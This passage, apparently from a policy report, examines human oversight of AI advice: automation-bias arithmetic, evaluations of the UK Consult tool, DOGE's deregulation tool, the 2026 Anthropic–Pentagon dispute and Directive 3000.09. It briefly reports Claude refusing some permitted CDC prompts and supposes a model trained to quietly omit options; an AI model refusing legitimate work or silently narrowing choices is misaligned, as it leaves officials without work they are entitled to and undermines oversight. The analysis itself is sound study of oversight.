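A reviewer who catches a fifth of the errors reduces the total number of wrong decisions only if they overrule less than about 2.2 percent of the correct advice. Above that rate, approving everything would produce fewer wrong decisions. Warning the reviewer to be more skeptical may not help, because general suspicion raises both the share of errors caught (*c*) and the share of correct advice overruled (*r*). The reviewer needs information that separates good recommendations from bad ones, such as the date of a satellite image.

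The count gives all mistakes equal weight, but they are rarely equally bad. Suppose every recommendation is to strike a target, and wrongly striking a civilian site is ten times as bad as wrongly sparing a military one. Approving everything then causes 100 units of harm. The reviewer in the third row makes more mistakes but causes only 84.5 units (8 wrongful strikes × 10, plus 4.5 targets wrongly spared). A political leader therefore has to say how the two kinds of error compare before anyone can judge whether a review is working.

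More accurate software makes reviewing harder. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review of earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors when systems were consistently accurate than when their accuracy varied. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) reports the argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because systems that fail more often keep people alert.

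The argument holds for attention but not always for results. If a system is right 90 percent of the time and a reviewer catches half its errors, five decisions in 100 are wrong, compared with two in 100 for a system that is right 98 percent of the time, even if nobody checks it. The more reliable system is worse only if its rare failures do much more harm or affect many decisions at once.

### What reduces over-reliance

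Military organizations favor training as the remedy, and the West Point results are encouraging. But participants were not randomly assigned to become cadets, so the experiment cannot show how much the training contributed. The nine-country results also suggest a risk that a short course, by moving officials from no knowledge of AI to a little, may bring them closer to the level at which people relied on algorithms most. A course in which officials find errors in their own office's system might avoid this better than a general introduction, but neither experiment tested such a course.

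Another approach is to make people decide before they see the advice. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) cites a 2021 experiment which found that "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people think before accepting a recommendation, can reduce over-reliance on AI. In the aircraft tests, where every participant answered before seeing the advice, members of the public gave in to about 18 percent of an algorithm's wrong recommendations. People who had opened Shaw and Nave's chatbot followed about 80 percent of its wrong answers. Answering first may explain part of this difference, but so may the different tasks and the fact that chatbot users had chosen to ask for help. The aircraft tests had no group that saw the advice first, so they cannot measure how much answering first helped.

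There is less evidence on showing uncertainty. None of the experiments on aircraft, strikes or puzzles appears to have tested showing a confidence level for each recommendation. The closest was the notice that an adviser was still in testing, which cut the cadets' rate of switching almost by half and barely affected the public's. Such a notice can only lower trust in all of a system's advice. Stated uncertainty helps a reviewer find the wrong recommendations only if it is higher for those than for the others.

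In the Israeli experiments, explanations made soldiers more willing to use the software, which helps when the problem is aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review of research on automation bias, which found that the most effective designs get people to verify the output independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow, however, can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

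Accountability also seems to reduce automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier findings that people show less of this bias when they must answer to others for their decisions, and that complex tasks and time pressure may increase it. It describes accountability as especially relevant to judges and other officials whom the public can see or vote out. The effect may weaken if officials can blame the software. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices* raises this concern about soldiers, who might take less care if they could blame a technological aid when something went wrong.

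Much of this depends on people knowing that they are dealing with a machine, which the commanders in the ship incident did not.

### Options that nobody showed

In all of these experiments, people judge something they are shown, such as a recommendation, a strike or a chatbot's answer. A political leader also needs to notice when an option is missing. A related failure studied in research on automation bias is the error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. *What is Human in Judgment?* acknowledges that its design could not test such errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

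Suppose software omits the best option from its list in 10 of 100 crises, and an official always picks the best option listed. The official will miss the best option in all 10 unless somebody asks for more options. Better judgment about the listed options would not reduce the number of misses, and a record of accepted and rejected recommendations would not show them.

Experimenters have a practical reason to avoid asking whether a menu left out the best plan, because this is hard to show without an agreed best plan. They can score judgments about whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, since each has a correct answer. Pfaff points out that tests of reliability suit such tasks much better than they suit planning, because a failed plan may still have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on bad reasoning.

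None of these experiments varies which options officials see, but one that did would not be difficult to run. Researchers could present officials with the strait crisis and randomly include the blockade in the list of options or omit it. They would record who asked for more options, who named a blockade without prompting, and what each person chose. They could also tell some officials that software drew up the list and others that human staff did.

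The experiment needs the comparison with a complete list because some people will ask for more options whatever the list contains. If 30 percent of officials asked for another option when the blockade was missing and 25 percent did so when it was listed, the omission would account for only five percentage points. The researchers could then have half the officials write down the options they expected before opening the list. This is a version of deciding before seeing the machine's advice, and it might help officials notice missing options more than any warning about automation bias would.

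Showing officials more options may also change their decisions. Drawing on work with the legal scholar Yuval Shany, Shereshevsky argues that the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them. Armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or strike every target. If software proposes 50 lawful targets a day where analysts once found 100 a year, commanders may attack many more of them even if they review each one carefully. Shereshevsky presents this as theory and says it is unclear whether forces in a bitter urban war would show more restraint without the software. An experiment could test the effect by varying the length of the target list while holding its accuracy constant.

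Using such systems for a long time may also affect whether people think of options for themselves. According to an Air Force Research Laboratory paper described in Washington Technology, language models can make their users' reasoning more alike. Morteza Dehghani, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Southern California, says that models may discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions. An experiment lasting a few minutes could not detect such a change, so researchers would have to follow the same staff over months and periodically ask them to draw up options without the software.

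## Civilian ministries: AI summaries and shortlists

Ministers outside defense also choose from material that other people have cut down for them. A British department planning a new policy usually holds a public consultation, and the minister reads a summary of the responses. Since 2025, officials have tested Consult, software that sorts the responses into themes for these summaries. In the same year, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, built a tool that selected US federal regulations for repeal.

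### How Consult sorts a consultation

The Incubator for AI, a unit of the British government, developed a tool called Consult. The unit's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tests the tool on a consultation about disability benefits and describes three steps. The software first reads the available answers to a question and drafts a list of themes. The policy team then adds, edits or removes themes. Finally, a language model tags each answer with the agreed themes, and a dashboard shows how often each theme appears. *Consult*, a transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, states that the tool makes no decisions and that civil servants review its analysis.

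The efficiency case for using AI to analyze consultations is strong. The government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Outside consultants can charge up to £100,000 to analyze a single consultation, according to Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. When the Independent Water Commission reviewed water industry regulation in 2025, Consult sorted responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports these figures and the government's hope of saving 75,000 working days a year, worth £20 million.

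Software may also overlook less than people do. In large consultations, human analysts sometimes read only a sample of the responses, according to the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). The department's tool, which resembles Consult, processes every response.

### Consult against human analysts

Evaluators compare Consult's tags with a reviewer's by calculating an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. Recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult also found, and precision is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted. The score combines them:

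F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a reviewer tags an answer with themes A and C, but Consult tags it only with A, recall is 0.5, precision is 1 and the F1 score is 0.67. The evaluators average these scores over all the answers.

| Consultation | Answers with identical tags | F1, Consult and reviewer | F1, two human reviewers | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | 60% | 0.76 | Not measured | 23 seconds |
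| Water industry | Not given | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 | Not given |
| Disability benefits | 73% | 0.816 | 0.710 | 19 seconds |

The benefits test was the largest, with 125 people reviewing 87,738 responses. Consult did about equally well on answers from people with and without disabilities.

These scores probably overstate Consult's performance somewhat, because reviewers in the Scottish and benefits tests saw its tags before deciding on their own. In the Department for Transport's tests, its own tool scored 0.75 against people who had tagged the answers independently and 0.93 against reviewers who started from its output. The two tests used different data, so the gap does not measure the effect of seeing the tags first, but the department acknowledges the risk of anchoring. Sorting opinions into themes is also partly subjective, even for people. In the benefits test, pairs of reviewers who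 had seen the same tags still agreed with each other less than Consult agreed with a single reviewer.

One official comparison is misleading. The UK government reports that in the water review Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 percent of the time. Matching at least one of two groups is easier than matching a single group. If Consult had a 60 percent chance of matching each group, independently, it would match at least one 84 percent of the time. Consult also does better on F1 scores, which are a fairer comparison.

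### What a list of themes leaves out

The Scottish consultation, on treatments such as Botox and lip fillers, shows how the software can miss points people make. Reviewers could tag an answer "Other" if it made a point that wasn't on the list. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) found in *Consult Evaluation* that Consult used this tag 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed the software's "No Reason Given" tag because they thought the person had given a reason.

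Some of the 793 were reviewers' mistakes, or their way of marking negative answers. But when the reviewers looked again, they felt that most of the missing points had been on a longer list of themes that Consult had drafted, and were lost when that list was shortened.

The evaluators also concluded that Consult's errors hardly changed the ranking of themes, which they treat as the main influence on policy. On one Scottish question, however, Consult's top theme differed from the reviewers'. In the benefits test, the evaluators excluded from the ranking any theme that appeared in fewer than 5 percent of answers, so a theme raised by 249 of 5,000 respondents would not have been ranked.

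That threshold makes sense for measuring general opinion, but a rare objection can matter more than a common one. If only one pharmacist points out that a draft law on cosmetic injections would accidentally stop clinics from using Botox for migraine, the minister still needs to know. The Department for Transport tries to solve this problem by having its tool list "golden insights", rare points that may be important for policy, for officials to review separately.

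Organized campaigns cause the opposite problem. The Independent Water Commission (2025) reported that 48,345 of its 50,114 responses came through four campaigns. One question about who was responding received 1,650 answers through the Commission's own channels and 24,340 through a campaign survey. If an open question drew the same numbers and analysts merged the answers, an objection raised by all 1,650 direct respondents but no campaign respondents would appear in only 6 percent of answers. If analysts set the campaign aside, they would discount the views of thousands of real people. The Commission merged campaign answers with the others where the questions matched, noted where this had raised the totals, and reported the remaining campaign answers separately.

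Counting themes also hides how strongly people feel. A one-line complaint about a clinic and a long account of a disfiguring injection can each add one to the same total. The Commission's policy experts read long submissions individually, but most of these came from organizations such as water companies, regulators and charities. Questionnaire responses from the public depended more on the software.

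A minister who reads only the summary cannot see these losses. Officials can open the original answers through the dashboard, and in May 2025 the UK government promised that they would always review the themes and the sorting. That promise may be hard to keep, since the Scottish reviewers already wanted to limit human checks to a share of the answers. The Department for Transport makes checking the tags optional and asks officials to concentrate on the list of themes, which is sensible because software cannot tag an answer with a theme that is not on the list. In the department's independent test, its tool found 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified.

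As of September 2026, the Incubator for AI was testing Consult on a few live consultations and planned a wider rollout in 2027.

### A tool for repealing regulations

DOGE had a much more ambitious goal for its tool. It wanted to eliminate half of all federal regulations by the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration, in January 2026. According to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which summarizes a July 2025 Washington Post report, the tool would analyze about 200,000 regulations, and a presentation projected that about 100,000 of them would be eliminated. The tool had already processed 1,083 sections of regulations at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in under two weeks. Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations* reports that, according to the presentation, the tool also wrote "100% of deregulations" at the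 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of slides and instructions released under the Freedom of Information Act, shows how staff checked the tool's output. Each row of a spreadsheet held one section of a regulation, with a finding on whether a statute required it. Staff could agree, disagree or exclude the section. If they agreed that no statute required a section, its review was essentially over, and lawyers could then edit the draft repeal.

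The instructions made deletion "the default case". Staff had to write about three or four sentences of justification to keep a section the tool had marked for deletion, but only one sentence to delete a section it had marked to keep. Suppose the tool marks 500 sections for deletion, agreeing takes 10 seconds, and defending a section takes five minutes. Accepting all 500 deletions would take less than an hour and a half, but saving 100 of the sections would take more than eight hours. Talbert described the same kind of imbalance in targeting software.

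The tool's options were also narrow: keep a section, delete it or delete part of it. Staff who thought a regulation needed substantial rewriting could say so only "as a last resort". An agency head who wanted to make a rule cheaper without abolishing it would have found few proposals for doing so on the list.

Some of the tool's nine criteria required political judgments, such as whether a regulation's costs to private parties appeared to outweigh its public benefits, or whether the regulation impeded innovation. But the slide on the model's inputs lists only legal authorities and the text of statutes. Without evidence on costs or accidents, the model would have had to rely on its training or on the wording of its instructions, which were more than 8,000 words long.

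According to TechSpot, the reported errors were misreadings of the law. No public evaluation comparable to Consult's seems to exist, so it is unclear how common such errors were. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* (May 2026), a former Labor Department employee said that language models could not make reasoned judgments about the recent Supreme Court decision on which DOGE partly based its criteria. The same person said that DOGE's estimate of how long people take to review comments was "wildly incorrect", because even fairly urgent rules often took weeks.

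DOGE claimed in its slides that the tool would save 93 percent of the time spent on rulemaking and free lawyers for more valuable work. Regulations become outdated, and few officials have time to reread thousands of them. A president who wants fewer rules may reasonably ask civil servants to justify the ones they administer, since staff can be attached to their own programs. In Feaver's terms, making deletion the default could be a way to prevent shirking. But it also weakens the check on the software, because the staff who know a rule best have to do extra work whenever they disagree with the software.

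It is still unclear whether HUD has written or repealed any rule based on the tool's advice. FedScoop reported that HUD's list of its AI systems does not include the tool, and that HUD's press office did not answer questions about whether the department had deployed it.

### Principals and agents in a ministry

| | Consult | DOGE's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The minister | The agency head, who answers to the president and must follow laws passed by Congress |
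| Agent | The policy team and the Incubator for AI | DOGE and the agency staff who review its list |
| Monitoring | Officials check themes and tags, and evaluators publish tests | Staff and lawyers review the recommendations |
| Possible sanction | The department can redo the analysis or stop using the tool | The agency head can reject the list or drop the tool, and a court can strike down a repeal |
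| Could the leader see what was left out? | Only by having someone return to the original answers | Proposed deletions were visible, but not rewrites or objections that staff never wrote down |

In both cases, some of the agents have an interest in the result. A policy team may prefer a summary that supports its proposal, and selective adherence could lead it to accept convenient tags too easily. The Scottish reviewers thought Consult reduced this bias because it drew its themes from the answers rather than from their expectations.

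Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, apply principal-agent theory to AI in public administration more generally. They accept that software has no intentions, but argue that biased data or badly defined goals can make its output differ from what the principal wants. They warn that officials may be unable to assess how the system reaches its results, manage without it, or contest its decisions. Dependence is especially important for sanctions, because a department that has lost the staff who used to analyze consultations cannot credibly threaten to switch the software off.

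They tested how the public reacts to these problems in an online survey experiment in the United Kingdom and analyzed responses from 1,198 participants. Each participant read three short descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare benefits and bail. They randomly varied whether the descriptions said people did the work alone or with help from AI. Some descriptions of AI mentioned only its benefits, while others added a paragraph on one of the three problems.

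On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in government was 3.21 when people did the work and 3.71 when participants read only about AI's benefits. But the feeling of losing control also rose, from 4.14 to about 4.5. It reached 5.43 when the description mentioned dependence or the difficulty of assessing AI, and 5.36 when it mentioned the difficulty of contesting decisions. In all three cases, trust was lower than when people did the work. Between 66 and 71 percent of the participants who read about these problems wanted the state to use less AI.

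The comparison is somewhat uneven, because no group read a warning about the faults of human officials, who can also be hard to understand or challenge. The experiment measured citizens' feelings, not whether ministers had lost control. Still, it suggests that satisfaction with an efficient service is a poor sign that people feel in control of it.

### The European Union's duty of human oversight

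Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when a system gives information or recommendations to people making decisions.

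The duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it. It will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in areas that the act lists, such as public benefits, policing and migration, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

The act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so Article 14 would not cover a program that ranks targets for an army. It would probably not cover a tool like Consult in an EU ministry either, since summarizing consultations is not on the act's list of high-risk uses. Even in listed areas, a system that only performs a preparatory task can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk and does not profile people. That exemption could cover much of the filtering. Article 14 also mainly protects a person's ability to reject an output, rather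 than their ability to find out what it omits.

### More ways to find a bad filter

Civilian ministries are easier to check from outside than armed forces are. The public learned about the default and the unequal justifications because Democracy Forward, an advocacy group, obtained the HUD documents through freedom-of-information requests. By contrast, the Pentagon had still not released its report on the Minab school strike nine months later. The developers of Consult have published its code and test results. The Scottish Government's *Regulation of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* (2024) links to the responses that people agreed to make public, so anyone can compare them with the official summary and look for missing objections.

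Courts can also intervene. In January 2025 the High Court in London ruled that the British government had run an earlier consultation on disability benefits unlawfully, partly because it had misled the public about its proposals. The case did not involve AI, but it shows that a court can examine how a department consulted people as well as what it decided. In the United States, judges must decide for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its legal authority, so an agency cannot defend an unlawful repeal by citing an interpretation of the statute produced by software. Unlike a missile strike, a repeal can be reversed, because a court can restore the regulation.

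These checks have gaps. In the public copy of the HUD slides, the section headed "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance" contains only a reference to an exemption from disclosure. A source familiar with the documents told FedScoop that nobody can tell from the Federal Register, the government's official record of rules, whether the tool influenced a particular repeal. Someone harmed by a repeal could therefore challenge it in court without knowing that software had put the regulation on the list.

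## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Training had shaped most of the behavior of the language model behind DOGE's tool before anyone gave it instructions. Companies that train such models influence the options officials see, much as Echevarria expected outside suppliers to do. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, fought in public and in court over how much say a supplier should have.

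### From contract to ban

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the events, most of which neither side disputes. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users came to allow foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software selects and attacks targets without a person.

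In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of defense work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the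 Department of War* (2026).

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth also barred the military's contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The war with Iran began the following day, while Claude was still in use inside Maven.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the negotiations, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter the same day. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the letter covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts and said Anthropic would sue.

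OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The company and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was describing a competitor, so his judgment is weak evidence of what the layer does. But if the layer can block requests, OpenAI's model also reaches officials through a filter. Some employees of OpenAI and Google later supported Anthropic in court in their personal capacities.

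### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and challenges under one of them go straight to an appeals court in Washington.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
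| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| First decision | Blocked the measures on March 26 | Refused to suspend the designation on April 8 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, September 25 |

The district court held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. Michael's four-page risk memo was dated March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to ban all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

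The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result under the broader law. The majority wrote that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped it more than once from doing tasks for government users. The majority counted this as manipulating the product, whatever the company's motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* summarizes the dissent by Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who thought the law covered only subversive or deceptive manipulation. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced terms it disliked.

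Both rulings can stand because they involve different laws. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but the appeals ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and it was still pending on November 20. Morse expects the court to grant the request because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

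### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's main argument is that voters can remove a president but not a company's executives, so a company should not decide which lawful military operations its tools may support. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over operations. According to MeriTalk, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that a military cannot plan with confidence if it depends on a tool whose vendor keeps control over some of the tool's lawful uses.

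Michael's example was a meeting on December 4, 2025, where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. Under such an arrangement, a commander might have to wait for an executive to answer the phone. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

The two sides also disagree about what happened when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. The appeals court treated this as a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use, one that left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence was that Anthropic had said the operation would violate its terms. The district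 court found that the record did not show what concerned the executive, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

Anthropic gives a different reason for each limit. It argues that current models are too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons, although Amodei accepts that such weapons may eventually be critical to national defense. On surveillance, he argues that the law has not caught up with the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He agrees that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose another supplier, and he offered to help it switch.

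The reliability argument resembles a manufacturer's warning about what its product can safely do. An informed buyer may still disagree, and the Pentagon has its own testers. The surveillance limit is harder to defend this way because it rests partly on a view of what the law should forbid, which legislators normally decide. But the Pentagon's argument also has a gap, because Congress is part of the elected government too, and where it has not yet considered a new use of AI, "any lawful use" leaves the executive branch to judge what is allowed.

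The appeals court's majority called the dangers each side feared "deeply sobering" and left the president and the secretary to balance them, in a passage quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). That settles who may choose the Pentagon's supplier under the 2018 law, but not who shapes the advice a model gives after the Pentagon has chosen it.

Neither of the disputed limits would have kept Claude out of that advisory role. Amodei lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the military uses Anthropic already supported. If either side had won the negotiation outright, Claude could have kept helping to select information and draft options.

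### Training, refusals, defaults and updates

The district court describes three layers of protection around Claude. In the version built for national security users, the layers differ greatly in how they could affect an official's options.

| Layer | How it works | Possible effect on options |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic shapes the model's behavior before delivery | Can change any answer, often without a visible sign |
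| Monitoring | Software records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see | None directly, because it cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Users promise in a contract to avoid certain uses | Openly rules out some uses, but Anthropic cannot enforce it through the software |

The contract dispute concerned the most visible of these layers. Training is much harder for officials to inspect. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" whose principles include balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. Amodei has said this training gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". Michael warned in his memo that a model might contain "hidden biases".

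When a model refuses a request outright, the user can see that something is missing. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. The agency's staff could see the problem, and Anthropic worked with them and its partners to fix it. But suppose planners in the strait crisis ask a model for five options, and its training makes it slightly less likely to suggest a large strike, or more likely to attach warnings to one. The planners still get five options, and they can't tell from the answer that a sixth was nearly included.

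Defaults can have the same effect. A contractor that builds a model into a planning program may give it standing instructions to list three options, put the least risky first or keep each description short. In that case, neither the official nor the company that trained the model chose how the options are presented.

The Pentagon has more control over updates than Michael's memo suggested. The memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. To change the model's behavior, Anthropic has to train a new one, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before use. The Pentagon therefore decides when a new version enters service, but not what Anthropic changes in it. The government then shifted its argument to the risk that a future model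 might arrive with harmful changes already built in.

Testing could reveal some of those changes. Suppose the old version leaves the blockade off its list in 10 percent of drafts and the new version does so in 30 percent. A planner who asks the new version once and sees no blockade cannot tell whether the model has changed or the omission was chance. If testers ran each version 50 times, they would expect about five omissions from the old one and 15 from the new one, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. But they would have to know to look for the blockade. The Pentagon's testers compare a model's answers with earlier results and with human responses, so they could find such a gap if their prompts included political crises as well as technical tasks.

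Other AI companies' models raise these problems too. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. A company that declares no limits on military use still has to decide how cautious, agreeable or wordy its model should be, and those decisions also affect the advice the model gives.

### Decision sovereignty

One response is to make the supplier easy to replace. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, define "decision sovereignty" as a state's ability to control six parts of a process that uses AI:

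- which outputs may inform which actions
- which model or reviewer handles each task
- which version of a model runs, and when it changes
- when a system refuses a request or passes it to someone senior
- what the logs record
- who gives final approval

Suppliers can weaken this control even if they mean no harm and a person still gives final approval. They can do so by building restrictions into a model, updating it, or threatening to withdraw it. They may also be the only ones who know why the model suppressed an answer. Over time, staff may get used to one model and stop asking for things it does badly.

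In their design, commercial models do the analysis, while state-controlled software controls how that analysis is used. Planners in the strait crisis would send their request to the state's software, which might pass it to two companies' models. Each model would return options in the same format. The state's software would check the options against the government's rules, send doubtful ones to senior reviewers, and record which model and version produced each one. A person would have to approve any action. If one company withdrew its model, the government could connect another without rebuilding the rest of the system.

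The design would have addressed part of the Pentagon's problem, because Anthropic's refusal would have mattered less if the Pentagon could have moved its work to another model within days. Recording versions would also help investigators trace a change in advice to a new model. But the proposal is conceptual, and Wei and Shu report no experiment. They also withhold their own system's internal methods as trade secrets, so a government could not judge from the paper how well that system works.

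Changing suppliers would replace one company's influence with another's. In Payne's simulated crises, models from three companies behaved very differently under the same rules, which suggests that the choice of supplier could matter a lot. The state's software could block an option that a model proposed, but it could not add one that no model had suggested unless somebody had programmed it to request omitted options.

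Running two models side by side would help more than swapping one for the other, but much less if both companies trained on material with the same gap. Suppose each model leaves the blockade off its list 30 percent of the time. Both lists would lack it 9 percent of the time if the omissions were independent, but about 21 percent of the time if the shared gap caused two thirds of each model's omissions.

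The state's own layer would also filter options. A common format with fields for the target, weapon and time of attack has no obvious place for a blockade or a negotiation. Officials can at least read and change the rules in that layer, and the people who write them answer to the government. But the planners in Omaha answered to the government too, and presidents still could not see the rules that shaped the nuclear war plan. Control by either the state or an authorized military institution would satisfy Wei and Shu's definition. Civilian control also requires that political leaders, or people who work for them, can inspect and change the rules the military uses.

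### Canceling a contract as a sanction

Unlike software, a company has revenue and a reputation to lose, so Feaver's logic of deterrence can apply to it. Detection was certain because Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and Hegseth had made the penalty clear three days in advance. Anthropic still refused to give up the limits, saying that doing so would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. In terms of the inequality, it therefore had a lot to gain from holding out. It may also have expected the courts to cancel part of the penalty.

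The contract was worth at most about $100 million a year. The largest threat to Anthropic was Hegseth's order to other companies, which the government later conceded had no legal basis. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. The appeals court doubted that the designation had done the company much harm, noting reports that its valuation had risen above $900 billion. But the injunction had blocked the widest measures since late March, so the company's growth does not show how it would have fared under all of them.

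The government also found it hard to do without Anthropic. Hegseth had considered compelling the company to supply Claude, and the ban let the Pentagon keep using it for six more months. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. The district court took the government's continued interest as evidence that it did not really fear sabotage. But a buyer that distrusts a supplier would likely also stay interested if it had few equally good alternatives.

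The government's bargaining power depends less on the number of suppliers than on how many will accept its terms. Hegseth could credibly threaten to drop Anthropic because at least one other leading company was ready to sign. If every capable supplier had insisted on the same two limits, canceling one contract would have gained the Pentagon nothing. Each time the government excludes a company, the remaining companies also gain bargaining power, unless new ones enter the market.

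The sanction may have influenced other companies more than it influenced Anthropic. Trade associations told the district court that their members feared similar treatment. According to the National Law Review, the appeals ruling could even apply to a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. Suppliers may respond by accepting the government's terms, which is what the Pentagon wanted. But a company could also drop a limit from its contract while leaving its model trained to be just as cautious. The appeals court's reading of "manipulate" would cover that too, but officials would first have to discover the caution without a contract term that revealed it.

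## Rules on human judgment in military AI

One of the two limits that Anthropic refused to give up concerned weapons that attack without a person choosing the target. The Pentagon has had a policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. It is the best-known American rule on human judgment in the use of force, but it barely covers the software that proposes targets and drafts options. Other rules, in force or pending in December 2026, cover more of this software, though most are vague or lack the staff to enforce them.

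### Directive 3000.09

The directive, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the standard requires people to take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but does not require them to control it manually. A commander could, for instance, study an area and then release a weapon that finds its own targets there.

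Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before anyone uses it in operations. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

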